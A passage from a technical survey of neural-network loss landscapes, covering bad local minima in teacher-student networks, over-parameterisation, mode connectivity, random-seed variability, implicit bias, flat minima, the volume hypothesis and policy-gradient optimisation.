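The 6-unit minimum shows how a student gets stuck. Five units nearly match five of the teacher's units. The sixth points roughly away from the remaining teacher direction, with a component of −0.60 along it instead of the correct 1. The other five each have a component of 0.31 along that direction, which partly offsets the error. Turning the sixth unit slightly towards the correct direction would upset this balance and raise the loss.

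Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, found that this pattern accounts for whole families of minima. They used the same kind of teacher and student but tracked only the overlaps (scaled dot products) between the weight vectors of each pair of student units and each student-teacher pair. For Gaussian inputs, these overlaps determine the loss and the gradient, so a closed set of equations describes training for any number of inputs.

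Huang and colleagues solved these equations from 10,000 random starts with 17 units in each network. The final losses clustered at a few separate levels, each corresponding to a number of *anti-aligned* units, meaning student units that point away from a teacher unit. To predict the levels, they assumed that all anti-aligned units share one pattern of overlaps and all aligned units share another. This reduces the conditions for a stationary point to 11 equations, whose solutions closely matched the clusters. In simulations with 196 to 784 inputs and teacher vectors that were only roughly perpendicular, the clusters were wider but stayed around the predicted levels.

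They then kept the 17-unit teacher and gave the student one extra unit, then two. These students are over-parameterised in the sense that they have more units than the target function needs. The table gives the share of starts that ended at each kind of minimum.

| Anti-aligned units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
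| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One extra unit raised the success rate from about one run in eight to more than half, and two made failure rare. The exact rates are less certain because Huang and colleagues report conflicting figures. Other tables give success rates of 57.50% and 64.18% with 18 units, and one gives only 77.50% with 19. They also write that nearly all runs succeeded with one extra unit, which none of these figures supports. Still, the success rate rises with each added unit in every comparison of ordinary gradient descent. Safran and Shamir likewise found far fewer bad minima with one extra unit, and none in 1,000 runs with two.

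A single extra unit also helps less as the teacher grows. In Huang and colleagues' runs, students with one extra unit reached the global minimum 99.74% of the time with an 8-unit teacher but only 44.24% with a 19-unit teacher. Neither group tested more than 20 units, so we do not know how many extra units a student would need with a much larger teacher.

### How an extra unit opens a way out

Suppose a student network is at a bad minimum, and we replace one of its units with two that divide its weight vector between them. The network still computes the same function, so the loss does not change, but the two units' weights can now change independently. Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Safran and others that, under certain conditions, splitting a unit creates a direction of negative curvature, which makes the old minimum a saddle point in the wider network.

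Huang and colleagues tested this by adding small random changes to the weights at known bad minima. A student as wide as the teacher returned to the minimum, but a student with at least one extra unit escaped. In the wider network, they found no stable minimum with one anti-aligned unit, which fits the zeros in the table. They did find stable minima with two or more anti-aligned units, but these were new arrangements involving the extra unit, so studying the old minima would not have revealed them.

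The extra unit must also be able to shrink. When Huang and colleagues forced every student weight vector to keep a fixed length, even the best solutions for students with two spare units had a loss of about 0.355. The spare units' weights could not shrink to zero, so these units kept adding unwanted output. The activation function matters too. Students with leaky ReLUs, which let through a small fraction of negative inputs, also had anti-aligned units, but a few runs with an S-shaped activation showed none.

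Safran and Shamir conjectured that enough extra width might remove every bad minimum for their teachers. This is false for teachers in general. *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a teacher with two inputs and three hidden units for which students of every width from three upwards have a bad local minimum. This does not settle the conjecture for Safran and Shamir's teachers, whose hidden units have mutually perpendicular directions, because three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular. It also does not show how often training would reach these minima.

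Zimmermann and colleagues removed such minima by adding a *skip connection*, a trainable linear function that runs directly from the input to the output. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, so a student's output has a linear part and an absolute-value part. For Gaussian inputs, the loss splits into one error for each part. In a plain network, the same weights determine both parts, so changing a unit's weights to improve the absolute-value part may make the linear part worse, which can hold the unit in place. A skip connection removes this obstacle because it can correct the linear part by itself.

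The 6-unit minimum is consistent with this explanation. The linear part depends only on the sum of the weight vectors, and despite the misplaced unit, the student's sum is within about 6% of the teacher's in every direction. Turning that unit around would therefore disturb a linear part that is already nearly right.

Zimmermann and colleagues' positive theorem applies only when the teacher's weight vectors all lie in one plane, its output weights are positive, and the student is at least as wide as the teacher. Even then, the theorem only excludes bad minima whose output weights are not negative. A language model generated the proofs, and the researchers had them formalised in Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

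### When the network is wider than the dataset

A different argument applies to networks with more parameters than training examples, which is the stronger sense of over-parameterised. It uses the *neural tangent kernel*, and concerns only the small part of the landscape around the starting point. Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x with parameters θ, and θ₀ for the parameters at the start. For small changes,

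f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀).

The right-hand side is linear in θ, though not in x. Ma sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Close to the starting point, this approximation is accurate, so the squared error is almost convex in θ.
2. A point with zero training error exists within this region.
3. Gradient descent stays in the region and converges to that point.

Width helps with the second step. Fitting n examples with the linear approximation means solving n equations, and a network with more than n parameters can usually solve them. A wider network also has to move each parameter less. If p parameters each affect an output at a rate of 1, moving every parameter by e/p changes the output by e. The total distance moved is then e/√p, so a wide enough network can fit its data while the approximation is still accurate.

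This proves that training succeeds, but not that bad minima are absent. The flat-line minima of Yun and colleagues may still exist elsewhere, but training never goes near them. The result also requires a special choice of starting weights and learning rate. Ma points out that in practice, large initial learning rates or small batches usually move the parameters far from their starting values, and that the method cannot handle regularised training.

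Another limit is that a network whose parameters barely move works like a *kernel method*, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity. The guarantee on new inputs is then no better than a kernel method's. Ma cites a proof that, for one simple kind of data, a kernel method needs fundamentally more training examples than the best solution of a regularised network, though the proof does not show that training can find that solution efficiently.

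### Minima moved to infinity

A landscape can also lack bad local minima for an unhelpful reason. Yun and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Liang and others that adding a single unit with an exponential activation can eliminate all bad local minima. *Eliminating All Bad Local Minima from Loss Landscapes without Even Adding an Extra Unit* (Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi, 2019) showed that the same trick works on any loss whose lowest value is zero, whether or not it comes from a neural network.

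The one-parameter curve from the first section shows the problem. It has a bad minimum at x = −1, where the loss is 27, and a global minimum at x = 2, where the loss is 0. Call this curve L(x), add two parameters a and b, and minimise

F(x, a, b) = L(x)[1 + (aeᵇ − 1)²] + a².

Suppose L(x) is positive. The slope in b is zero only if a = 0 or aeᵇ = 1. If a = 0, the slope in a is −2L(x)eᵇ, and if aeᵇ = 1, it is 2a. Neither is zero, so F has stationary points only where L(x) = 0, and every local minimum of F is global.

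Yet training does no better, because the slope of F in x always has the same sign as the slope of L. Gradient descent with small steps still takes x to −1 from any start to the left of zero, while b keeps growing and a shrinks towards zero, keeping aeᵇ close to 1. With x at −1 and the best choice of a, F is 27.96 at b = 0 and 27.0025 at b = 3. As b grows, F keeps falling towards 27 without reaching it. The bad minimum has moved to infinity, and a run that heads there still ends with a loss of about 27.

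Ordinary networks have a version of this without anyone adding special parameters. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, describe channels along which two units become more and more alike while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The difference between the units then acts like a derivative. If σ is the activation function and c is the growing output weight,

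cσ(w·x + v·x/c) − cσ(w·x) → (v·x)σ′(w·x) as c → ∞.

The limit is a new kind of unit that the two original units cannot match exactly at any finite setting. The loss keeps falling along the channel, but extremely slowly. Martinelli and colleagues found that standard training methods often enter these channels in regression problems, and that the end point is easy to mistake for an ordinary flat minimum. A small gradient therefore does not show that a run has reached a local minimum. Safran and Shamir's curvature check is stronger because it proves that a minimum exists nearby.

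### Good minima with a hard target

Some functions are very hard to learn even when bad minima are absent or easy to escape. A standard example is *parity*, which is 1 if an odd number of chosen input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A modest network can compute parity exactly, but if the chosen bits are not known in advance, gradient descent cannot learn it in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits. This holds at least in the standard theoretical model of gradient descent, where each step uses an approximate average over the data.

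*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies this difficulty in *tree tensor networks*, which generalise deep linear networks by arranging the layers as a tree. Where branches meet, the network combines their outputs with a function that is linear in each separately, such as a product. Products let the network compute nonlinear functions, including parity.

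Furman and colleagues proved that, for any target such a network can represent, a local minimum is global if its weights are the smallest of any parameter setting that computes the same function. From any other point with a loss above the minimum, there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. These results cover parity as well as easy targets, so bad minima cannot explain why parity is hard for these networks.

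Furman and colleagues suggest that parity is hard to learn because of flat saddle points, as in the product of ten weights. They proved that when a tree tensor network has half-learned the parity of n bits, it can be at a saddle point where the first term in the loss's expansion that allows a decrease is of order about n/2 or higher. With 100 bits, moving a small distance t in the best direction would lower the loss by an amount proportional to t⁵⁰ or less. They did not prove that gradient descent gets caught at these points, so their link to the difficulty of learning parity remains a conjecture.

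## What repeated training runs show

Theorists can completely analyse only small or artificial networks. For larger ones, researchers train the same network several times, measure the loss at the final weights of each run and at points between them, and compare how the trained networks behave.

### The straight line from start to solution

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, looked for obstacles on the straight line between a network's starting parameters θ₀ and its final parameters θ₁. They computed the loss at

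θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

for a series of values of α from 0 to 1. They tested seven models, including image classifiers, a recurrent network for text and a deep linear network. The loss usually fell smoothly along the line, in a roughly convex curve. One convolutional network had a low barrier near its start. The line for one generative model crossed a second local minimum with high loss, which the training run itself had passed around. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that these tasks are relatively easy to optimise.

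The line isn't enough to support that conclusion. Drawing it requires θ₁, which training has to find first. A smooth descent along the line also doesn't show that the end point is good. On the one-parameter curve with valleys at −1 and 2, a run from −0.1 to the bad valley at −1 goes downhill all the way. The line also goes downhill all the way on the sum of 100 such curves, although a typical run there ends far above the global minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues cautioned that they had chosen only models that perform well, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) may work well only where there are no obstacles.

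Later work weakened the result further. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) found that the loss also falls steadily along a line from an unrelated random start to the same solution. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) constructs a function that is NP-hard to minimize but has a convex, decreasing loss along the line, and another that is easy to minimize but has a loss that both rises and falls along it. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) found that in larger modern networks the loss stays high until close to the solution, and that a barrier appears between the current and final parameters soon after training begins.

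Goodfellow and colleagues also measured the loss along straight lines between pairs of trained networks. The two networks in each pair had different *random seeds*, the numbers that fix random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. They found a barrier of higher loss between the two networks. Two solutions can have such a barrier on the straight line between them and still lie in the same valley. With the two-weight loss (vw − 1)², for example, the points (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) lie on one continuous curve of global minima, but the loss is about 600 halfway along the straight line between them.

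### Curved paths of low loss

In 2018, two groups independently found that curved paths can avoid these barriers, a property called *mode connectivity*. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained two networks with final parameters w₁ and w₂ and joined them by a curve with one adjustable point θ:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, for t from 0 to 1.

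At each step, their method picks a random t, computes the loss at that point on the curve, and moves θ to reduce it, keeping the ends of the curve fixed. The table gives the highest training loss they measured on each route. VGG-16 and the ResNets are deep image classifiers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Network and data | At the end points | On the straight line | On the curve |
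|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.018 | 0.657 | 0.024 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.569 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 |

On the straight line between the two trained networks, VGG-16's test error rose to 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes, but on the curve it never exceeded 7.01%, the error of the worse end point. The curve was 1.55 times as long as the line. A path of two straight segments joined at a single bend worked nearly as well.

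In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) used a method from chemistry to find low-loss paths connecting ten solutions for each of several architectures. They placed a chain of points between two solutions and repeatedly moved each point downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that the points did not slide back to the ends. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network with 12 channels had an average training loss of 0.54 at its solutions and 0.64 at the highest points of the paths. For a 100-layer DenseNet, whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers, the figures were 0.0005 and 0.0026. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3. The barriers were higher on CIFAR-100, where the loss of a 56-layer ResNet rose from 0.043 to 0.298. The losses at the highest points are upper limits, since the search may have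 missed a lower path.

A path of constant *accuracy* between two networks would be much less informative than the low-loss curves that Garipov and colleagues found. They show that a constant-accuracy path nearly always exists for ReLU networks without batch normalisation (a rescaling step between layers). If we multiply all the weights of an n-layer network by t and the biases of layer i by tⁱ, its outputs are multiplied by tⁿ. The highest-scoring class stays the same as long as t is above zero, so we can scale one network's weights and biases down almost to zero and then scale the other's up from there. The loss rises a lot along this path, unlike on the curves they found.

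The networks on those curves also behave differently from one another. For ResNet-164, averaging the predictions of the two end points gave a test error of 22.0%, while averaging those of 50 networks along a path with one bend gave 21.03%. The error could fall only if the networks make different mistakes. Draxler and colleagues found an overlap of at most 70% between the sets of test images that two of their ResNets or DenseNets got wrong.

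Draxler and colleagues attribute the paths to spare capacity, and a tiny network illustrates the idea. Suppose unit A computes ReLU(x), unit B computes ReLU(−x), and their sum is |x|. We want to exchange their roles without ever changing the output. With only two units this is impossible, because one of them would have to change direction while it is needed. A third unit C, whose output weight is zero, makes it possible:

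1. Set C to compute ReLU(−x), which has no effect yet, and gradually transfer B's output weight to C.
2. B is now free. Turn it round to compute ReLU(x), and transfer A's output weight to B.
3. A is now free. Turn it round to compute ReLU(−x), and transfer C's output weight to A.

*Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) found that multidimensional low-loss regions, not just curves, connect many independently trained networks.

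Draxler and colleagues suggest thinking of minima as points in a single connected region of low loss. Their evidence supports this for solutions that ordinary training reaches, but it doesn't show that the region is near the global minimum. The ten small convolutional networks had similar training losses, around 0.54, and fairly low barriers between them, but this doesn't show whether a network of that size could reach a loss of 0.3. The paths between them also don't rule out bad minima elsewhere. The 17-unit students that Huang and colleagues trained ended at several distinct loss levels, so repeated runs don't always reach even the same loss.

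### Reordering hidden units

Many of the barriers on straight lines come from an arbitrary choice of labels. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices before and after a hidden layer with activation σ, and P is a matrix that reorders the units, then

W₂σ(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ)σ(PW₁x).

Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, changes a network's parameters but not the function it computes. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶, and nothing makes two training runs arrive at the same one.

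Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that doesn't, if their hidden units are in different orders. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x| with input weights (1, −1). Swapping its units gives input weights (−1, 1) and still computes |x|, but averaging the two networks gives input weights (0, 0), which output zero for every x. If we first reorder one network's units to match the other's, the two networks are identical and the loss barrier between them disappears.

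Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in the order of units explain the barriers between SGD solutions in general. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) states the conjecture as follows: suitably reordering the units of one of two SGD solutions is likely to make the loss low all along the straight line between them, a property called *linear mode connectivity*. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) supported the conjecture in *Git Re-Basin* with three algorithms for finding the reordering. One matches units that respond similarly to the same data, another matches units with similar weights, and the third adjusts the ordering to reduce the loss along the line between the networks. They reported the first zero-barrier line between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, and argued that landscapes often have nearly a single basin once we account for reordering. By "basin"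 they mean a roughly bowl-shaped region of low loss, not the set of starting points that lead to one optimum.

Some networks without this symmetry also support the explanation. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* describes models in which designers fix some of each unit's weights so that the units are no longer interchangeable. Independently trained copies of these models connect along a straight line without realignment. For one family of linear networks, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that reordering units can always bring two global minima into the same connected piece of the zero-loss set, though the path between them may be curved.

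Ainsworth and colleagues themselves give a counterexample to the single-basin conjecture. *BUMP* (2026) notes that their demonstration covered only networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a layer, and architectures 16 to 32 times wider than the baseline. Later work extended it to networks with batch normalisation and networks with no normalisation. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that connectivity improves with width and worsens with depth for ResNets on CIFAR-10.

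Reordering is not enough for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, point out that transformers have further symmetries. Each layer reads from and adds to a shared vector called the residual stream. We can rotate this vector if we also adjust the surrounding weights, because the normalisation step between layers depends only on the vector's length, or can be rewritten so that it does. Theus and colleagues measured the barrier between networks A and B as the largest value, over λ from 0 to 1, of

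L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)],

where L is the loss on test data.

| Alignment | Image transformer, CIFAR-10 | Image transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2-style language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Learned reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned reordering and rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The search for these alignments used training data to lower the loss near the middle of the line. The low-loss lines still exist, because the alignments leave each network's function unchanged. But all the models in the table have only six layers, and the language-model result comes from a single pair. A barrier of 0.41 is also not negligible, because it makes perplexity (the exponential of the loss) about 50% higher at the barrier than at the ends.

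Much of the distance between trained networks in parameter space therefore comes from how their units are labeled and which coordinates are used. Connected solutions can still behave differently, as the image classifiers did on their test images.

### Global minima that generalise badly

As E and colleagues pointed out, a network with more parameters than training examples often has global minima that generalise very poorly. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) asked whether SGD ever ends at one.

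Liu and colleagues constructed starting points from which SGD reached global minima that generalised badly. They used only the training inputs, without the labels, so they could not have deliberately started SGD at a bad global minimum, where it would trivially stay. By contrast, independent runs from ordinary random starts tend to generalise about equally well.

This result suggests that good generalisation depends on both SGD and the usual starting points. If SGD always led to solutions that generalise, the starting point would not matter.

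### The same model with another seed

Seed studies train the same model several times with different random seeds to measure how much the solutions vary under ordinary training conditions. Language models do not reach zero loss on their training text, so these studies compare runs with similar loss rather than known global minima.

Repeated training runs agree well on broad measures. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent across seeds, with some outlier runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a baseline model with 3 billion parameters from three seeds, and the runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tasks.

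Averages can hide differences between models, and the same three models differed by up to 1.6 points on a test of grammar. The study tested whether initial training on artificial data helps. The estimated effect of this training on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 depending on the seed, so a researcher with one seed could have reported either harm or benefit.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to each next word or word fragment. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again in all but the smaller models. This last phase was faster in larger models. Predictions were more alike for frequent words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words. Scale thus seems to make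 solutions more alike in behaviour as well as in loss, though unevenly.

Seeds can matter more in *fine-tuning*, where developers train an existing model further on a narrower task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports accuracy over five seeds on standard language tasks. On one task, the standard deviation was about 4.3 percentage points (a variance of 18.22). No seed was best across tasks. On a test of 1,000 questions, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar of ±3.4 points, which reflects only the choice of test questions.

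Repeated runs differ most on data unlike the training data. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. They trained the models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as code names, so a model could learn the map only from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. They tested generalisation on examples that mixed cities from the two groups.

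All 278 pretraining losses fell within a 5% band. After fine-tuning, the median accuracy on new questions of the familiar kind was 0.89. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 models scored 0.30 or more. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to generalise better, but loss accounted for only 17% of the variance, and only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among those top 15. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models in the middle of the range.

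Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal maps of the cities. They took two models that generalised poorly and continued pretraining them with an extra term in the loss,

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²,

which pulls the activations after the fifth layer towards those of a model that generalised well. With this term kept on during fine-tuning, accuracy on mixed questions rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training the same two models to copy the good model's *outputs* on pretraining text instead left them at about 0.07. So two models can give similar answers on all the data that developers check, yet differ internally in ways that matter later.

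The setting is artificial, and the losses were matched only to within a 5% band, though the spread remained when Yang and Park matched them more closely. They repeated the copying experiment in two of the Pythia language models, and activations from deep layers again transferred better generalisation, but they did not show a sevenfold spread in those models.

### Margins and the optimiser's bias

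When two solutions have the same loss, the loss cannot explain why training reaches one rather than the other. One possible explanation is the optimiser's *implicit bias*, a tendency towards certain solutions that comes from how it updates the weights rather than from the objective.

Linear classifiers provide the clearest case. Suppose each example xᵢ has a label yᵢ of 1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of w·xᵢ. The logistic loss is

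L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)).

If some direction of w classifies every example correctly, making w longer in that direction pushes the loss towards zero without ever reaching it. This works for every such direction, so the lowest achievable loss is the same for all of them. Soudry and colleagues nevertheless proved in 2018 that gradient descent converges to the direction with the maximum *margin*, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples (as summarised by Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, 2026).

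This happens because, once w is long, each example contributes to the gradient with a strength of about exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ). An example with yᵢ w·xᵢ = 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with yᵢ w·xᵢ = 20. The examples nearest the boundary therefore determine the direction of w almost entirely, and training moves the boundary away from them.

No equally simple rule is known for deep networks in general. Pakman and colleagues cite an argument by Arora and others that no explicit penalty can fully capture the bias of gradient-based training. They also cite evidence that large learning rates favour simpler internal features, and that gradient descent without random sampling can match SGD with explicit regularisation added. The noise in SGD may therefore be unnecessary for good generalisation, even if the optimiser's bias is important.

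### Flat and sharp minima

Another explanation is that training favours flat minima, where the loss rises slowly in every direction, and that these generalise better. Garipov and colleagues trace this view to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber and to later experiments by Keskar and others. Training with small batches tends to find flat minima, while training with large batches tends to find sharp ones, which Keskar's group reported did worse on test data. The intuition is that the test loss is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and the shift raises the loss less at a flat minimum.

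Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that scaling up one layer of a ReLU network and scaling down the next to match changes the flatness of a minimum but not the function the network computes. The two weights in the loss (vw − 1)² can be rescaled in the same way. At a global minimum, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 2(v² + w²), so the larger is 4 at (1, 1) and about 20,000 at (100, 0.01). The model computes the same function at both points, so it must generalise equally well.

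This shows that raw curvature doesn't determine generalisation. It doesn't refute the experiments, because ordinary training rarely produces weights as lopsided as 100 and 0.01, and flatness could still help predict generalisation among the networks it does produce. Pakman and colleagues report that measures of flatness often correlate with generalisation, but researchers still dispute whether flatness causes it.

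### The volume of good solutions

Training may also find good solutions because there are more of them. The *volume hypothesis*, proposed by Chiang and colleagues in 2022, holds that, among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that don't. Any reasonable search would then probably find a good one, and the optimiser's bias would be secondary. The bad starting points of Liu and colleagues are compatible with this if random initialisation almost never produces them.

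Chiang and colleagues used *Guess & Check*, which draws random parameters until a network fits the training data. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) note in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that these networks generalised about as well as trained ones, at least on very simple tasks. Pakman and colleagues describe a conflicting 2024 experiment in which Peleg and Hein found that guessed networks generalised worse than those trained by SGD. Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier result to the choice of initialisation and the way the loss was normalised. But guessing becomes impractical as the dataset grows, and Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples and two classes.

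A 2026 study by Yang, Zhang and others used simulation methods from physics to estimate volumes with larger datasets. Its results supported the volume hypothesis in many cases. At low training loss, the most common test performance was often at least as good as that of carefully tuned SGD. In one example, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to 1 or −1, and estimated g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Their method walks at random through the settings, flipping a few weights at a time. It accepts a move from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′) with probability

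min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)),

using its current estimate of g, and raises that estimate for each combination it visits. This discourages the walk from returning to common combinations, so it also explores rare ones that guessing would never find. When it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimate is close to correct.

The table gives test accuracy for their basic network. "Typical" means the most common accuracy among all settings that fit every training example. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

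| Training examples | MNIST, typical | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, typical | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

As the amount of data grew, the advantage of gradient descent fell from 30 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data increase.

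The shrinking gap in accuracy makes this conclusion look more secure than it is, because any such gap tends to narrow as both methods approach 100%. With 30 examples from MNIST, the typical solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and this ratio rose to 2.2 with 600 examples. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 1.7 to 1.4. In the deeper and wider networks, the ratio also rose on MNIST and fell on Fashion-MNIST. Even with 600 examples, gradient descent beat the typical solution in every case. Full-batch gradient descent also beat SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons, which is further evidence that the advantage does not come from SGD's noise.

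The volume hypothesis also needs an explanation for why good solutions take up so much of parameter space, since the test data determine which solutions are good but don't affect their volume. Pakman and colleagues therefore treat volume as a consequence of *simplicity bias*, meaning that random parameters are much more likely to produce simple functions than complicated ones. If a random draw computes the target function with probability 2⁻²⁰, Guess & Check needs about a million draws on average to find it. It then behaves roughly as if it were choosing among a million candidate functions, however many parameters the network has, and the number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of that number, about 20. For a complicated target the probability is far smaller, so volume doesn't keep the number of examples low.

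Theoretical results on the volume hypothesis are mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, where a product of matrices must reconstruct a larger matrix from partial information. It proves that the hypothesis fails when the width is large compared with the depth, so good generalisation there requires gradient descent. Other theoretical work has supported the hypothesis for some wide and deep networks, and Alexander and colleagues suggest that whether it holds may depend on subtle relations between width and depth.

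## Policy optimisation when the gradient is exact

A reinforcement learning run can end with a poor return because the agent estimates its gradient from a limited number of trajectories, which makes the estimates noisy, or because the return landscape has bad local optima. Theorists separate these two causes by assuming that the agent knows the exact gradient, which one can compute in small problems by averaging over every trajectory. Any stall that remains comes from the landscape or the optimisation method.

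### A trap with two moves

Consider an agent that makes two moves per episode, each either A or B. The sequence AA pays 1, BB pays 2, and a mixed pair pays nothing. Suppose first that the agent cannot tell its two moves apart and remembers nothing. Its policy is then a single number, the probability p of playing B, and its expected return is

J(p) = (1 − p)² + 2p².

The slope is 6p − 2, which is negative below p = 1/3 and positive above it. Gradient ascent ends at AA, with a return of 1, if it starts below 1/3, and at BB, with a return of 2, if it starts above 1/3. AA is a local optimum with half the best return, and a third of evenly spread starting points lead to it.

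Now let the agent observe its first move. Its policy has three numbers: p for playing B first, a for playing B after A, and q for playing B after B. The return becomes

J = (1 − p)(1 − a) + 2pq.

When p = a = 0, the agent plays AA for any q. If q is below 1/2, this is still a local maximum, because opening with B would return only 2q on average. But while p is zero, the agent never reaches the state where q applies, so we can now raise q from 0 to 1 without changing the return. Raising p then steadily increases the return from 1 to 2.

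Gradient ascent does not find this path on its own, because the slope in q is 2p, which is zero at AA. If an agent always follows A with A and climbs the exact gradient in small steps, p falls as long as q is below 1/2, while q rises at a rate proportional to p. Solving the two equations shows that p reaches zero before q reaches 1/2 whenever p + q < 1/2 at the start. This condition holds for an eighth of the possible starting points, compared with a third for the agent that could not observe its first move.

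Starting some episodes immediately after a B removes the trap. In those episodes q affects the return even if p is zero, so q rises towards 1. Opening with B then has an expected return of nearly 2, so p rises too.

### Gradient domination

Two papers from 2019 show when this remedy works in general: Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, and Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*. Both cover *tabular* policies, which have a free entry for every state and action, so that the parameters can be the action probabilities themselves. The return is not concave in these parameters (its surface is not a single dome). It does satisfy *gradient domination*, which means that a policy's shortfall from the best return is at most some multiple of the slope at that policy. In Agarwal and colleagues' version,

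J_ρ(π*) − J_ρ(π) ≤ maxₛ [d*(s) / d_π(s)] × max_π̄ (π̄ − π) · ∇J_μ(π).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ρ is the distribution of starting states we care about, and the left side is the gap in return between the best policy π* and the current policy π from those starts.
- μ is the distribution of starting states during training, which may differ from ρ, and ∇J_μ(π) is the gradient of the return from the training starts.
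- d*(s) is the discounted share of time that the best policy spends in state s when it starts from ρ, and d_π(s) is the same share for the current policy when it starts from μ. The largest ratio measures how badly the current policy neglects some state that the best policy uses.
- The last factor is the largest first-order gain available from moving towards any other policy π̄. It is zero at a stationary point.

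To see why the inequality holds, suppose the current policy is not the best. Then in some state that the best policy visits, some action would do better than the current policy does there on average. Shifting probability to that action raises the return at a rate proportional to how often the current policy visits the state, so the slope can be zero only if the current policy never visits it.

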